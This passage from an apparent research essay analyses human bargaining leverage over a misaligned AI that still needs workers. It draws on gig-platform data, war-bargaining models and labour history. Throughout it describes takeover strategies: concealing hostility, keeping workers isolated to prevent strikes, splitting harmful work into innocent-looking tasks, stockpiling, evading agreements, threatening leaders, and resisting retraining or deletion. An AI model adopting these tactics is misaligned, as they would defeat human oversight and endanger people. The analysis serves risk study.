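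Only 37 tasks were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no recorded worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found more listings at the end of May, though not necessarily more finished work. Searches of RentAHuman and a rival site returned 981 listings, and requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. Removing advertisements and other posts that weren't jobs left 779, and just under half of these required physical action. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 names.

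These labels are a poor guide to how many employers are AIs. In February, 99 of the 303 tasks had come through channels meant for software, but the site labelled all their posters as human. People can use the same channels, so the true share could be higher or lower. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were working for an AI or a person.

Nobody could currently make a living from the site. To earn the $40,000 a year that Forethought gives for an American manual worker, someone would have to complete 1,600 tasks at the median price, about twice as many as YeckehZaare found in total. speckx's *RentAHuman Platform Review* summarises the experience of a writer who looked for gig work there and found mostly AI start-ups wanting publicity. Even simple errands can go wrong, as when a $40 job to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants but remained undone (Landes, *Rent-a-Human*).

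A few jobs look more like what an AI would need while it still depended on people. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an account that asked someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied. RentAHuman's own description, published by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies among its live projects. Some of the people collecting that data may be helping to train their replacements, like the workers steering robots in Liuzhou.

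The evidence comes almost entirely from one website. YeckehZaare found a single listing on one rival marketplace and none on another, and both were still nearly empty in August. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that researchers need to repeat such measurements on other platforms and at other times before generalising.

For simple jobs, though, enough people seem willing to work. The median task in February had 29 applications. But an AI would depend much more on grid operators and chip engineers than on people who photograph shopfronts, and we can learn almost nothing about what those operators and engineers would accept from a website that pays $25 a task.

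### Dubious jobs and harmful orders

Some people also apply for jobs that should make them suspicious. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a request for workers to create Google accounts in bulk for $12 to $15 drew 87 applications, and a request for help with one-time security codes drew 79. Another poster offered $60 an hour for someone to pose as a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings.

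Some applicants might have backed out before committing any crime, once they understood the job, and others may never have understood it. In one set of seven listings, an automated system asked people to phone a public library and report what they learned to a computer program. Each call could seem harmless to the caller, and an AI could divide a harmful project into steps that all look ordinary.

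When people do recognise the harm, many still obey. The best-known evidence is from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants didn't know were fake. According to the summary in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts, but only about 20% did so when the experimenter left the room. When two people posing as participants refused to continue, obedience fell to about 10%.

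Milgram's experimenter was human, so these rates may not apply to an AI. Like the absent experimenter, an AI giving orders through an earpiece would not be in the room, but it could watch through a camera and respond to every hesitation. Even 20% obedience could be enough if the AI needed only a few people and could choose whom to ask. The result with two refusers is more encouraging, because it suggests that people find it much easier to refuse after seeing a colleague do so.

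### Lower pay from a machine

One experiment suggests that knowing their boss is a machine can make people more tolerant of lower pay, although it might also make them less willing to work for one. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe. Each player had three ten-minute rounds under the same manager. After each round, the manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, ratings that paid nothing, 20 cents and 50 cents respectively.

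The researchers randomly assigned the players to a human manager, a human advised by an AI, or one of two AIs. One AI applied rules about how fast a player progressed, and the other had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos. Players reported their motivation before each new round, and the motivation figures below are regression estimates of how their answers differed from those of players under the human manager.

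| Manager | Players | Average pay per round | Difference in motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94 | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by an AI | 95 | 26 cents | −0.04, not significant |
| Rule-based AI | 98 | 18 cents | −0.07, not significant |
| AI trained on video ratings | 95 | 11 cents | −0.14, significant |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, but players rated its decisions as equally fair on average. Players with a human manager felt much more unfairly treated when they got a lower rating than they had given themselves. This reaction was weaker with the rule-based AI, and Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less disrespect in a low rating from a machine. However, the AI that paid about 60% less lowered both motivation and perceived fairness.

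The evidence that the rule-based AI did not damage motivation is weaker than the paper's title implies. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from −0.20 to 0.05, so the experiment is consistent with no effect but also with a drop as large as the one the harsher AI caused. The managers also differed in ways other than being human or machine. The rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts as intermediate, so players may have been reacting partly to how uniform its ratings were.

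If the result holds in real jobs, an AI employer might face less anger over low pay than a human one, and workers might be slower to use whatever leverage they had. But the players were mostly young men who spent about 40 minutes on a game for small sums. They also couldn't talk to each other, so they had no way to respond collectively.

### Drivers, warehouses and organised workers

Software already manages many people for much longer than 40 minutes. Dong and colleagues summarise field research showing that call-centre programs monitor calls and keystrokes, and that Amazon uses wearable devices to track its warehouse workers' locations and movements. They also report that ride-hailing and delivery workers under algorithmic management drive longer hours for lower earnings. So an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to direct human workers, at least where the job consists of short, repeated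 tasks that a machine can easily check.

The same research describes some of these workers gaming the system, leaving the platforms and organising collective resistance. They know which company they are fighting, and their complaints are about pay and working conditions. Their behaviour may be a reasonable guide to how people would treat an AI that seemed to be an ordinary employer, but a poor one to what people would do if they learned that the AI was hostile. They might then be angrier, but also much more afraid.

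Organising is also easier for people who can talk to each other. The baristas in Stockholm share a counter, and within weeks they had a shared way of mocking their manager. Someone who takes a job on RentAHuman may never meet the others working on it, so an AI trying to avoid a strike would have a reason to hire that way. Keeping workers apart would be much harder in power stations and chip factories, where people have to work side by side.

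## Bargaining theory: what temporary leverage is worth

Suppose the people in a power station or a chip factory learned that they were working for a misaligned AI, and that it still needed them. They could threaten to stop, and the AI might promise them almost anything if they carried on. But it would have to keep most of those promises later, when it no longer needed the workers. States whose relative power is changing face the same difficulty, and political scientists' models of it help to show what leverage is worth when both sides know it will end.

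### Why a promise can fail when both sides want it

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One answer is that they hide their strength or willingness to fight in the hope of a better deal, and then misjudge each other. The other is the commitment problem. Both sides may like a deal today, but it is worth little if one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can prevent that.

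Fearon's main example is a state in decline. Its rival will be stronger next year and will demand more then, whatever it promises today. The most the rival can offer now is to concede everything for a year. If that doesn't make up for what the declining state expects to lose afterwards, the declining state does better to attack while its odds are still good. Even if it doesn't expect an invasion, it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's phrase. This problem remains even if the two sides understand each other perfectly.

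Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder, and Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. He doubts that this reasoning alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

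*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism in models of civil wars, coups and surprise attacks. Each side's fallback is what it can expect to get by fighting. Bargaining fails if the rising side's fallback grows by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. Slow changes in power are therefore much less dangerous than large, rapid ones.

A misaligned AI would be the rising side while it still depended on people. They could cut off its power or stop making its chips, but they would expect to lose that ability.

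### A worked example

Suppose there are two periods, now and later, each worth 1 to whoever controls it. People would win an open conflict with probability 0.8 now but only 0.1 later. A conflict destroys a fifth of the value that remains. If people act now, they can expect:

0.8 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.28

Each side's expected value is its chance of winning, times the number of periods (two), times the four-fifths of the value that survives. For the AI, this is 0.2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

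If people wait, the AI can at most let them have everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, they could expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from a conflict, so the AI need not offer them more. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.08, and people do better by acting now.

Both sides would prefer a binding promise that people will get 0.4 in the second period:

| What happens | People get | The AI gets |
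|---|---|---|
| People act now | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| People wait, with no binding promise | At most 1.08 | At least 0.92 |
| People wait, with a binding promise of 0.4 later | 1.40 | 0.60 |

Any binding promise between 0.28 and 0.68 would leave both sides better off than a conflict. But in the second period, the AI can raise its total from 0.60 to 0.92 by offering people 0.08 instead of 0.4. People can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise, and the AI loses a deal it would have liked.

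The figure of 1.08 assumes that the AI makes the final offer. If people made it instead, they could hold out for 0.28, because the AI could expect only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a conflict. Waiting would then be worth 1.28, the same as acting. Powell's test also gives a tie, because the AI's fallback rises from 0.32 to 0.72, and that increase of 0.40 equals what an immediate conflict would destroy. With only two periods, the value of waiting therefore depends heavily on who is better at negotiating, which would probably be the AI.

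If the future is long, acting now and waiting are no longer tied, and acting now is better. If every later period is like the second, acting now gives people an expected 0.64 of the value of every period. Waiting gives them at most 0.28 of each period after the first, however well they negotiate. Over enough periods, that loss outweighs even a generous share of the first.

In models like these, the rising side wants peace because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that real states don't always behave this way. They give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples of weak but rising states that went to war. An AI that expected its makers to replace it soon might be another exception, because its power would be about to fall.

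### When people aren't sure that the AI is hostile

So far people have known what they were dealing with. Suppose instead that the AI might be loyal, and that a loyal AI would give them 0.9 in each period, or 1.8 in total. A hostile AI copies it at first, giving them 0.9 now and then only 0.08, or 0.98 in total. Acting still yields 1.28 in either case. If h is the probability that the AI is hostile, people should act only if:

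1.28 > 1.8 × (1 − h) + 0.98 × h

That requires h to be above 0.52 / 0.82, or about 63%. People who thought the AI was equally likely to be hostile or loyal would wait, and half the time they would regret it. The hostile AI would get 1.02, more than three times what it could expect from a conflict.

Secrecy can therefore help an AI more than strength does. To deter people who knew it was hostile, the AI in this example would have to reduce their chance of winning from 80% to below 67.5%. But if people thought hostility was less than about 24% likely, they wouldn't start even a conflict they were certain to win, so the AI wouldn't need any weapons at this stage. Certain victory would be worth 1.6, and they would expect more than that from waiting, because the AI is probably loyal and very useful.

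Talking to the AI wouldn't show whether it is hostile or loyal. Fearon shows that the other side learns nothing from a statement if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, because every kind of opponent would say whatever got it the best terms. Hostile and loyal AIs would both promise good treatment. Good behaviour isn't much better as evidence, since the hostile AI in the example easily makes up later for what it loses by behaving well. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice that the wrong kind of opponent would be unwilling to make. Accepting a strict limit on robots might qualify, because a hostile AI would have to give up its takeover, while a loyal one would lose only some growth.

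A reliable test for hostility would also be valuable. If the AI is equally likely to be hostile or not, a perfect test would be worth 0.15 to people in this example, because half the time it would lead them to act and get 1.28 instead of 0.98. They would need the result before their chance of winning collapses, because in the second period they would only learn that they had lost.

People might have secrets too. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army would fight. Russia refused to compromise partly because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct this mistake by explaining its strength, because Russia wouldn't have believed it, and that revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work. People with a plan to cut off an AI's data centres would have the same problem. The plan gives them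 leverage only if the AI knows about it, but an AI that knew the details could prepare for it.

The example is drastically simplified. It assumes that defeat leaves people with a small share of the value rather than dead, so people who expected a hostile AI to kill them might reasonably act on a much weaker suspicion. It also assumes that attacking a loyal AI yields as much as attacking a hostile one, and that people can only wait or fight, although they could also pause the AI or limit what it controls. It also treats humanity as one actor. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states, and argues that there is a significant risk that they would attack each other before one of them developed superintelligence.

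### Few workers, many volunteers

The number of people an AI needs is a poor measure of their leverage. If a chip factory can't run without one particular team, that team can stop it as surely as the whole workforce could. Leverage could therefore stay high while the number of essential people fell from millions to a thousand, and then vanish when machines took over the last few jobs.

The last thousand workers the AI needs might do very well for themselves. If avoiding a stoppage is worth $10 billion to the AI, it could pay ten million workers up to $1,000 each, or a thousand workers up to $10 million each. It could therefore make a thousand people rich and give nobody else anything. Those people would hold humanity's bargaining power and have a strong reason not to use it on everyone's behalf.

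How suddenly leverage disappears also matters. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that gives its holder military strength, such as the Golan Heights. If each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight. The weakening side concedes step by step and gets, in total, what it could have expected from fighting at the start. But a large enough jump in the odds can lead to war. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value at stake, Powell's result implies that the jump must be at least 25 percentage points for war to occur.

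Automated factories are like that territory, because each one that people allow makes their next refusal less damaging to the AI. If automation is gradual, people might get a fair deal at every step and still have nothing left to bargain with at the end. If their leverage depends on a few jobs that machines could take over in a month, they have a reason to act before that month. But they might not know when it is about to start. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable people are.

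Refusing to work is also a collective action problem, because people could gain by acting together but each has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose 10,000 people have the right skills and the AI needs any 1,000 of them. A strike works only if more than 9,000 join. Each person who refuses loses a wage for certain but will almost never determine whether the strike succeeds. If the AI needed 9,000 of the 10,000, 1,001 strikers would be enough. Skills that take years to learn therefore make each worker harder to replace and a strike easier to organise. Dockworkers and printers in the past tried to control who could do their work for much the same reason.

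The AI could make the problem worse by rewarding people selectively. A striker who helped to prevent a takeover would be protecting everyone, including those who kept working, but the AI could give money and medicine only to those who kept working. It could also threaten people selectively. Shulman suggested to Patel that an AI with enough hacked information might know where individual leaders were and threaten to kill them that day. A leader might resist a threat to the country ten years away but give in to an immediate threat to their own life.

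### Mutual dependence and stockpiles

People would also come to depend on the AI. If it ran hospitals, deliveries and payments, a conflict would destroy much more of what people wanted to keep. Suppose a conflict in the worked example destroyed half of the value instead of a fifth. Acting now would be worth 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.8, and waiting would be worth up to 1.05. People would then wait even though they knew the AI was hostile and they had an 80% chance of beating it. Waiting becomes the better choice when a conflict would destroy more than a third of the value.

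This mutual dependence can prevent conflict for a while, since the AI would also lose a lot from one. But as machines take over human jobs, the AI needs people less, while people probably need the AI more. With every useful service the AI provides during this period, people would lose more by refusing it anything later. This can happen without the AI intending it, just as it would with an ordinary company selling the same services.

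Stockpiles can also reduce workers' leverage without any new robots. Suppose it takes 120 days to train replacements for a group of technicians and the AI has spare parts for 90 days. If the technicians walk out, their absence disrupts the AI's operations for only the last 30 days. With another 30 days' worth of parts, it wouldn't disrupt them at all. A stockpile is most useful against workers whose absence takes months to have any effect, such as miners, and of little use to an AI that has just lost power. Stockpiling would also look innocent, since many companies keep extra parts in case of shortages.

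People could do the same in reverse by preparing hospitals and water systems to run for a few months without AI. A refusal would then do less harm to the people refusing, so it would be more believable. In the worked example, this would bring the share that a conflict destroys back down.

### Payment in advance

The simplest protection against a partner who might break a promise is to ask for payment first. That is difficult here because the AI is poor now and expects to be rich later. In the worked example, people would need 1.2 in the first period, plus the 0.08 they can expect in the second, to do as well as they would by acting, but the first period is worth only 1 in total. An AI might promise each helper a share of a vastly larger future economy, but it couldn't hand any of that over yet.

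Anything the AI gave its human collaborators would also have to be hard to take back. Money in a bank, land and company shares all depend on someone enforcing the owner's rights, and a much stronger AI could ignore those rights. A cure would be harder to take back, because people would keep the knowledge and the healthy years they had already enjoyed. Collaborators could therefore make a real bargain for a few good years, but not for their children's safety from the AI, unless the payment also left the collaborators better able to defend themselves.

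### Keeping control of something the AI needs

People might instead ask for control. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because that may prevent an attack on it. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. An AI could similarly agree to let people keep the only advanced chip factories, or agree that robots would never run the power grid.

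In the worked example, suppose such an agreement keeps people's later chance of winning at 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.1. The AI must then offer them 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the second period, which it couldn't credibly promise before. People don't have to trust the AI, because they could expect as much from a conflict. Even a later chance of 0.35 would make waiting as good as acting. Laws that slow automation would work in the same way, by stopping that chance from falling too fast.

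The AI would accept the limit if the alternative were an immediate conflict, since it would get 0.6 instead of 0.32. However, a hostile AI that people still trusted could expect 1.02, so it would try to avoid any such agreement. It might also sign and then cheat, for example by building a second chip factory under another company's name. Control of an asset protects people only while the AI can neither copy nor seize it, and only if the switch isn't a computer the AI can hack.

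Agreeing on what to hand over would be difficult too. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. A government might be just as reluctant to approve one more robot factory, however small, if it couldn't tell which factory would end its leverage.

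### Why elites gave poor people the vote

People seem to have turned temporary power into something lasting when Western countries extended the vote. Britain did so in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and other countries followed a similar path. Taxes rose from about 8% of British national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and much more of the money went to the poor. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why a rich elite would agree to this.

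They argue that the elite extended the vote because it feared a revolution and couldn't prevent one with money alone. In their model, the poor can revolt only in some periods. A frightened elite can offer them money, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. The vote is a better offer because it lets the poor set taxes themselves from then on. *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2004) makes the general point that groups that hold power in practice today try to change institutions so that they will hold it legally in the future.

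Surprisingly, the elite in the model is less likely to extend the vote when the threat of revolution is frequent. If the poor can threaten revolution in most periods, the elite will have to keep paying them, so its promise to pay is believable and it can keep political power. If the threat is rare, that promise isn't believable, and the elite has to extend the vote to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. They published a correction to the paper in 2018. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that the correction concerns the proposition containing this result, so the exact conditions should be treated with some caution.

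People's leverage over a misaligned AI would be an extreme case of a passing threat, because once lost it might never return. By this reasoning, collaborators should ask for a share of control while they can get it, rather than for high wages. Promises of continuing payments would be much more believable if the AI needed something every year that only people could provide.

But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that excluding people becomes difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties. Much of that difficulty presumably arose because British workers could still strike and riot, and because the country still needed them in its factories and army. An AI that needed nobody would face little of it. A human vote on what the AI may do would protect people only if someone other than the AI could carry out the result.

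The model also leaves out the difficulty of acting together. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor can deny a share of the winnings to anyone who doesn't join the revolution, and they set aside the possibility that everyone waits for someone else to act. For people facing an AI, withholding rewards from those who don't help and getting people to act without waiting for others could be the hardest parts.

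Elites may have extended the vote for reasons other than fear of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss others, including changing values among the elite and competition between its factions for new supporters. They think these played some part, especially in giving women the vote, but that the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer people got it in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If values mattered more than they think, these reforms depended less on bargaining and more on what the stronger side happened to want.

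### Contracts with an AI

People can break promises too, and a company that finds its AI somewhat misaligned will want to retrain or delete it, so the AI has a reason to resist first. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this leaves both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

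In their view, a legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve this. People would give something up by honoring such a right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when that suited them. The right also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no amount that people could give up would make both sides prefer peace. A contract not to attack each other would be no better, because a successful attack might leave no court and nobody to sue.

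Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If it didn't deliver, a court could make it pay. Each deal is small enough to enforce and leaves both sides slightly better off. In the model, a trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

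There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could expect to still have something to sell each other in the future.

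The figure of 1,667 also depends on both sides being extremely patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But at some discount rates, no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Real trades could be very frequent, which would make the discount on each one tiny, but an AI in a hurry might still prefer to attack.

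In their final model, mutual attack is a stable outcome as well as peace, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace only if each trusts the other to do the same.

A more serious objection is that the period of dependence may have a foreseeable end. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a series of trades with no fixed end. If both sides know that people will have nothing to sell after a certain date, the AI has no reason to hold back after that date, and people have a reason to act before it. Contracts would then enrich both sides for a few years without solving the problem Fearon described.

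Legal rights might even bring forward the date when an AI no longer needs people. An AI with its own property could legally buy robots, build chip factories and openly hire people. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that rights would make AIs more powerful, but argue that the incentives for peace outweigh it. Their argument seems plausible for an AI that will need people for decades, but much less so for one five years from self-sufficiency.

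### When the AI no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing to offer, but they think that could take longer to happen than many expect. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them. They compare this to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers so that it could use every chip for something more valuable.

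This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If the AI were short of energy, feeding and housing people would be a waste, and Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to take all the energy and let people starve. Even if chips were the scarce resource, a robot might be able to do a person's job with a cheap chip that was useless for anything else. And comparative advantage implies only that some trade would benefit both sides, not that the pay would be enough to live on.

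The AI would also have to prefer trading with people to taking what they own. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other. The prospect of a long future together doesn't deter them, because the loser would be dead and unable to retaliate. If people owned land and power stations that were worth more to the AI than anything they could make for it, the AI would have the same incentive to attack, and a much better chance of succeeding.

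People could try to keep the ability to do damage after they had lost the ability to help. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system, modelled on a Soviet one for launching nuclear weapons, that would destroy resources valuable to the AI if it took over. Fearon points out that a declining side would keep its bargaining power if it could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in, and a dead hand would help it do so. But an AI might find a way to disable the system, and a false alarm could be catastrophic. Shulman told Patel that such threats may deter AIs less than they deter people. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of an AI, so its goals may not include the survival of any particular copy, and it might accept enormous destruction if it could rebuild afterwards.

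Other AIs might enforce the deal if they were strong enough and wanted promises to people to be kept, but people would then depend on those AIs' goals instead. A self-sufficient AI might also keep its word because it cared a little about people, and Redwood Research estimates that keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources. But if it cared, it might have spared them without a bargain.

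The most valuable thing people could ask for during the period of dependence might therefore be to replace the AI with a loyal one. In the worked example, a loyal AI gives people 0.9 in the second period without enforcement, which is more than a hostile AI would agree to promise. But a hostile AI would get nothing if it let people replace it, and it can expect 0.32 from a conflict, so it would rather fight. People could offer to run it for a few hours a day on its own goals in return for standing aside. It would then have to trust them to keep doing so after it had given up any means of forcing them to.

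## Labour history: workers who bargained before machines replaced them

Dockworkers and printers have bargained with employers who were about to need far fewer of them. The three cases below are only analogies for a misaligned AI, because those employers were people who wanted profits, and three cases can't establish a rule. But they are a useful check on the bargaining models because they involve real promises, some made long enough ago that we can see how they turned out.

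### The West Coast docks in 1960

In the 1950s nobody could load a ship on the American West Coast without the dockworkers' union, the ILWU. The union enforced rules on how heavy a load could be and how many men had to handle it. Some rules created extra work, for example by making dockworkers rehandle cargo that arrived already stacked on pallets.

The dockworkers could see that mechanisation was coming. Labor Arts describes a rapid increase in labour-saving devices on the waterfront during that decade. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's leaders realised that they could resist for only so long before a showdown. They negotiated from 1958 to 1960, while they still had bargaining power.

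The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) represents the employers. Its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let them change how the work was done, bring in machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. In return, they would add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. If machines reduced the work, the fund would guarantee each man a certain number of paid hours a week. It would also pay for other benefits, including early pensions.

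The guarantee covered only men who were fully registered at the time, so it excluded later recruits. It didn't cover work lost to a fall in trade, and if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink. FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, roughly seven times what went into the fund. The dockworkers also got wage increases, but the employers seem to have kept most of the gain.

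Neither side had to trust the other for long, because the employers paid year by year and could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of an unauthorised strike, and an arbitrator settled disputes. Salib and Goldstein recommend a similar series of small trades between people and AIs.

The employers' right to use labor-saving machines has lasted much longer than the payments, which the agreement promised only until July 1966. The PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes a current clause, worded much like the 1960 agreement, that forbids the union to interfere with the use of "labor-saving devices". The PMA says the arbitrator has upheld these provisions. Driverless vehicles have since eliminated hundreds of jobs at California ports, according to Fortune (2024).

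This makes the agreement look like a poor deal, in which the dockworkers sold a permanent right for temporary payments. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director at the time, was more positive. Air Freight News quotes his 1979 judgement that the dockworkers' setback was "only temporary" and that they had mostly accepted the machines, partly because the work became easier. He had taken part in the negotiations, so he had a reason to defend the result.

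The dockworkers also gave up less than the contract suggests. Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that union pressure has made automation very slow at the Los Angeles and Long Beach terminals. People at the two ports told the magazine that terminal operators that want to automate have to approach the port commission together with the union. *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a dispute with only about 250 security workers could have led to a strike at the same complex, the country's busiest container port. The union traded away its contractual right to refuse machines, but its members could still stop the port, and that seems to have protected them more than the fund did.

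### The East Coast docks in 2024 and 2025

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). Its previous contract prohibited fully automated equipment and gave it an effective veto over partly automated systems, according to The Spokesman-Review. In 2024 the union's president, Harold Daggett, demanded a complete ban on both.

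That October, 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days. Fortune (2025) reports that they returned to work after employers agreed to raise top pay by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. The two sides gave themselves until 15 January to agree on automation, and they reached a deal a week early.

The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' group, runs until 30 September 2030. Until then, employers can't build fully automated terminals or use remotely operated cranes to load ships. Before buying most other new technology, they have to notify the union and negotiate over how many people will work with it. Local negotiators get 120 days. If they don't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. An employer who gets no agreement at any stage would wait about seven months, plus the time arbitration takes.

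The union didn't get the ban it wanted. The older clause allowed partly automated equipment only if both sides agreed on staffing. Under the new clause, an arbitrator can settle the matter even if the union objects. Fortune's source said ports would have more freedom to modernise but would have to hire workers when they did. The union also won a minimum of one operator for each new yard crane when a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Cranes already in use can keep their existing staffing.

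A terminal that breaks these rules has to pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At the top rate of $63 an hour, that is the basic pay of about 29 full-time dockworkers. For a terminal that could replace a hundred people, the fine would be much less than the pay of the workers it replaced. But if the terminal refuses to admit the violation, the union can withhold its labour, which would cost the terminal far more.

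The union also had political help. President Biden promised not to use his legal powers to intervene in the strike, and kept that promise, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. In December, President-elect Donald Trump said further automation would harm dockworkers (Fortune, 2024). In ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), the union said this support gave its negotiations a major boost. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract.

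It's too early to know whether the limits on automation will last. In August 2026 Daggett was urging members to move containers quickly to counter the threat of automation, according to ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026). Evidently he didn't think the contract was enough protection. Supply Chain Dive (2025) quotes an employment lawyer who expects automation to cause tension in every future negotiation.

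An older East Coast bargain dates from 1960, when a board of arbitrators in New York decided that shipping companies should pay a royalty of up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the docks. The companies still pay it. They added a second dollar in 1971, which now funds healthcare, and a third in 1977, which, like the first, supplements dockworkers' wages. Dockworkers therefore received money for each ton of this cargo, however few hours of work containers left them. But prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1960, so the original dollar has lost most of its value. Dockworkers have also had to get the payments renewed in each new contract, and could strike if they weren't.

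### The printers at Wapping in 1986

London's newspaper printers started from a stronger position than either group of dockworkers. *Fatally Divided?*, Blissett's study of their defeat, explains that the print unions decided who filled vacancies, how many people worked each shift and who did which task. Strikes hurt publishers immediately because they couldn't sell a newspaper a day late. In 1979 printers at The Times won a year-long dispute over staff cuts and new technology, and Blissett thinks the victory strengthened their confidence in their own negotiating.

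Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, hid the purpose, but not the existence, of its new printing plant at Wapping, two miles from the newspapers' traditional home in Fleet Street. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1986), the Labour MP Ron Leighton said managers had invited union officials to tour the plant in 1983. In 1985 the company announced that Wapping would print a new paper, the London Post, which a participant writing in the Morning Star calls a front. Meanwhile, members of the electricians' union were learning to run the presses.

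The printers had plenty of warning. By June 1985 maintenance workers and engineers had heard from people fitting out the plant that it could print all the company's papers and that managers were hiring a different workforce. The maintenance workers and engineers held a meeting to share the evidence, but no officials from the production departments came. Some of those officials looked down on the maintenance workers, and others resented how those workers had voted in a union election. Managers then categorically assured the unions that none of this was happening.

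In early September someone smuggled out a trial copy of The Sun printed at Wapping. Even then, one important group of printers voted 520 to 306 against a 24-hour strike. The strike would have been approved if 108 of those who voted against it had voted for it.

By January 1986 News International's plans were clear, and members of the largest print union voted 3,534 to 52 to strike. They walked out on 24 January. The next day the company dismissed all 5,500 strikers, and its papers continued to appear. According to the TUC's *The Wapping Dispute*, 670 new printers did work that had employed 6,800 people in Fleet Street.

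The printers lost their bargaining position because the company had secretly prepared to replace them quickly, while nothing they could see at work had changed. They planned their strike as if the company still depended on them. Stopping the papers would have done as much damage in January as a year earlier, but the printers could no longer stop publication.

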